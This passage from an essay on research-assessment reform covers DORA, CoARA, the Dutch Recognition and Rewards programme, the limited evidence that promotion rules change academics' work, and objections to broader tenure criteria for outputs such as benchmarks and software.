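Individual universities can cite two international agreements in support of changing their rules. One is the 2013 Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which anyone can sign. Under its 18 recommendations, institutions should look beyond journal metrics and consider the value of all research outputs. DORA also publishes a practical guide for universities and ReformScape, a searchable collection of promotion policies where departments can look for wording to borrow.

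CoARA, the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, grew out of a European agreement drafted in 2022 and makes firmer demands. Members commit to recognising diverse contributions, relying mainly on qualitative judgement by peers, and ending inappropriate uses of impact factors and the h-index. They must write an action plan and report on it within five years. By October 2025 the agreement had nearly 900 signatories and the coalition had close to 800 member organisations. Uribesalgo wrote in March 2026 that both CoARA and DORA were still growing, but the amount of guidance could overwhelm even committed institutions.

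A candidate at a university that has signed can quote the commitment to the department chair as a good reason to give a benchmark a fair reading. But the commitment doesn't determine which heading the benchmark goes under, and a tenure committee may never have heard of the commitment. The five years end in 2027 for CoARA's earliest members, so there should soon be a better record of what they have done.

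The Netherlands started earlier, in 2019, when its universities, university medical centres, royal academy and main research funders published a joint position paper, *Room for everyone's talent*. The paper became the basis of the national Recognition and Rewards programme. It proposed that academics could build careers on different mixes of research, teaching, impact on society and leadership, and called for more credit for teamwork and less counting of publications. Each university decides how to apply this to its staff.

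The programme met strong opposition in 2021, after Utrecht University announced that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion. Raymond Poot of Erasmus University Medical Center and many other scientists objected in an open letter. They feared that decisions would become more arbitrary without measurable criteria, and that young Dutch researchers would do worse in international competition, where such measures still mattered. Supporters, including many early-career researchers, replied that these measures had rewarded the wrong things.

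An impact factor describes a journal, so it is poor evidence about any one paper. But a university that stops using it needs people with the time and knowledge to read the work instead. The worry about competition abroad is also reasonable, especially for academics on temporary contracts, who may soon need a job at a university with older rules.

Some supporters of reform have doubts about parts of it. Elizabeth Gadd, then a vice chair of CoARA, warned the National Academies workshop against using assessment to encourage every kind of good behaviour. Gadd regards openness and research integrity as hygiene, like hand-washing, for which researchers shouldn't need a reward. By that reasoning, a candidate should get little credit for releasing code with a paper, which everyone ought to do, but could earn more for designing a new evaluation tool that other laboratories can use.

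### Whether wording changes behaviour

These reforms all assume that academics will do different work if the rules reward it. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

*How do career promotion policies affect research publications and open access?* (Pontika, Gyawali and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to addressing the question. It covers 143 promotion policies from seven countries, records which of 18 criteria each policy mentioned, and links the universities to their published papers. Despite its title, the article presents the dataset and doesn't test whether the policies had any effect. Pontika and colleagues say that establishing causes would need further work.

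Their data would be hard to use for questions about benchmarks or tools. None of the policies mentioned research data or open access, so the dataset has no universities with such a rule to compare with the rest. The team read only university-wide policies, which may be why it found fewer mentions of data than Alperin and colleagues, who also included departmental documents. Policies mentioned software at 75% of the Brazilian institutions, 11% of the American ones and none of the British ones, but the outcomes in the dataset are papers and citations, not software. The timing is also a problem, because the papers run to 2018, while the team collected the policies between 2019 and 2021, often without knowing when they had come into force.

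Older research on American universities is mildly encouraging. Demetry and colleagues describe a 2001–2002 survey of more than 700 chief academic officers, about two-thirds of whom said their institutions had made changes to encourage wider forms of scholarship. Officers at these institutions reported more support for such work among their professors than officers elsewhere did. But they were judging their own institutions' reforms, and universities with sympathetic professors may have been more likely to reform. In four case studies from the same period, more professors took up scholarship other than discovery after the rules changed. Other researchers found that reviewers often still expected grants and papers in leading journals.

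The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds biomedical research, now generally judges its scientists on preprints and hides journal names in its internal reviews. Since 2022, more than half of the major contributions from its laboratories have first appeared as preprints. This fits the idea that people respond to what their reviewers read, but preprints were becoming more popular in biology anyway.

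The MA3 projects could provide a better test. The University of Northern Colorado wants half of its departments to adopt new criteria by the end of its grant, which would leave the other half for comparison. Suppose the share of professors who maintain public software or data rises from 10% to 18% in departments with the new criteria, and from 10% to 15% in the rest. The new criteria would probably account for only three of the eight percentage points, since the other departments gained five without them. Even that estimate could be too high if the keenest departments volunteer first. The university could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which willing departments start early.

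### Objections to broader criteria

Broader criteria can lower standards, as critics often say, if a committee accepts a popular tool without asking whether it works. But a department can accept more kinds of work without lowering the quality it requires of each. WPI's policy, for example, applies Glassick's six standards to every form of scholarship. Closer reading can also make the process stricter, as it could in Lind's case. The risk of lower standards is greatest when a department adopts broader criteria before it has found anyone who can judge the work.

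The "five-legged sheep" problem, in which everyone has to excel at everything, is harder to avoid. Gadd observes that institutions tend to add new criteria without removing old ones. Assurances that there are many ways to succeed, like those from Stanford and Maryland, help only if the department also expects less of something else. If successful candidates usually have 15 papers, the department could say that 10 good papers and an important benchmark would also be enough. This trade-off is crude, but candidates can plan around it. A department that says only "we value both" probably expects 15 papers and a benchmark. Michigan State has at least made avoiding new expectations an aim of its project.

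A single university can't control what reviewers elsewhere think. Steven Goodman of Stanford told the National Academies workshop that this was one of the biggest barriers, because external letters often rely on conventional metrics. Briefing reviewers clearly should help with the letters, and disciplinary groups like the psychology council may gradually change the norms behind them. Neither will do much for a candidate who has to change jobs. An assistant professor who spends five years on software because one department values it could be in trouble if tenure is denied or a new dean interprets the rules differently. Until more universities change, candidates would be prudent to keep publishing some papers.

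Broader criteria also make cases harder to compare. Nobody can say exactly how many papers equal a testing standard that a regulator has adopted. But committees already compare theorists with people who build robots, and two candidates with 15 papers each may have done work of very different value. Comparability matters most when candidates compete for a fixed number of posts. American universities usually judge each tenure case against a standard, so the committee can decide whether Lind's record is good enough without ranking it against a colleague's. It should still write down its reasons briefly, so that the next candidate with a similar tool gets similar treatment.

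Favouritism is the most serious concern, particularly in a field as small as AI safety. A citation count is a poor measure, but a committee can't easily change it to help a friend. Demetry and colleagues review research suggesting that personal characteristics such as gender and race influence decisions more when criteria are vague. A rule that only tells reviewers to consider "impact in all its forms" could therefore be worse than the one it replaces. Specific criteria, strict conflict-of-interest rules and written reasons for decisions reduce the danger. A department can also have two members write separate assessments of the same file, and discuss any large disagreement before the vote.
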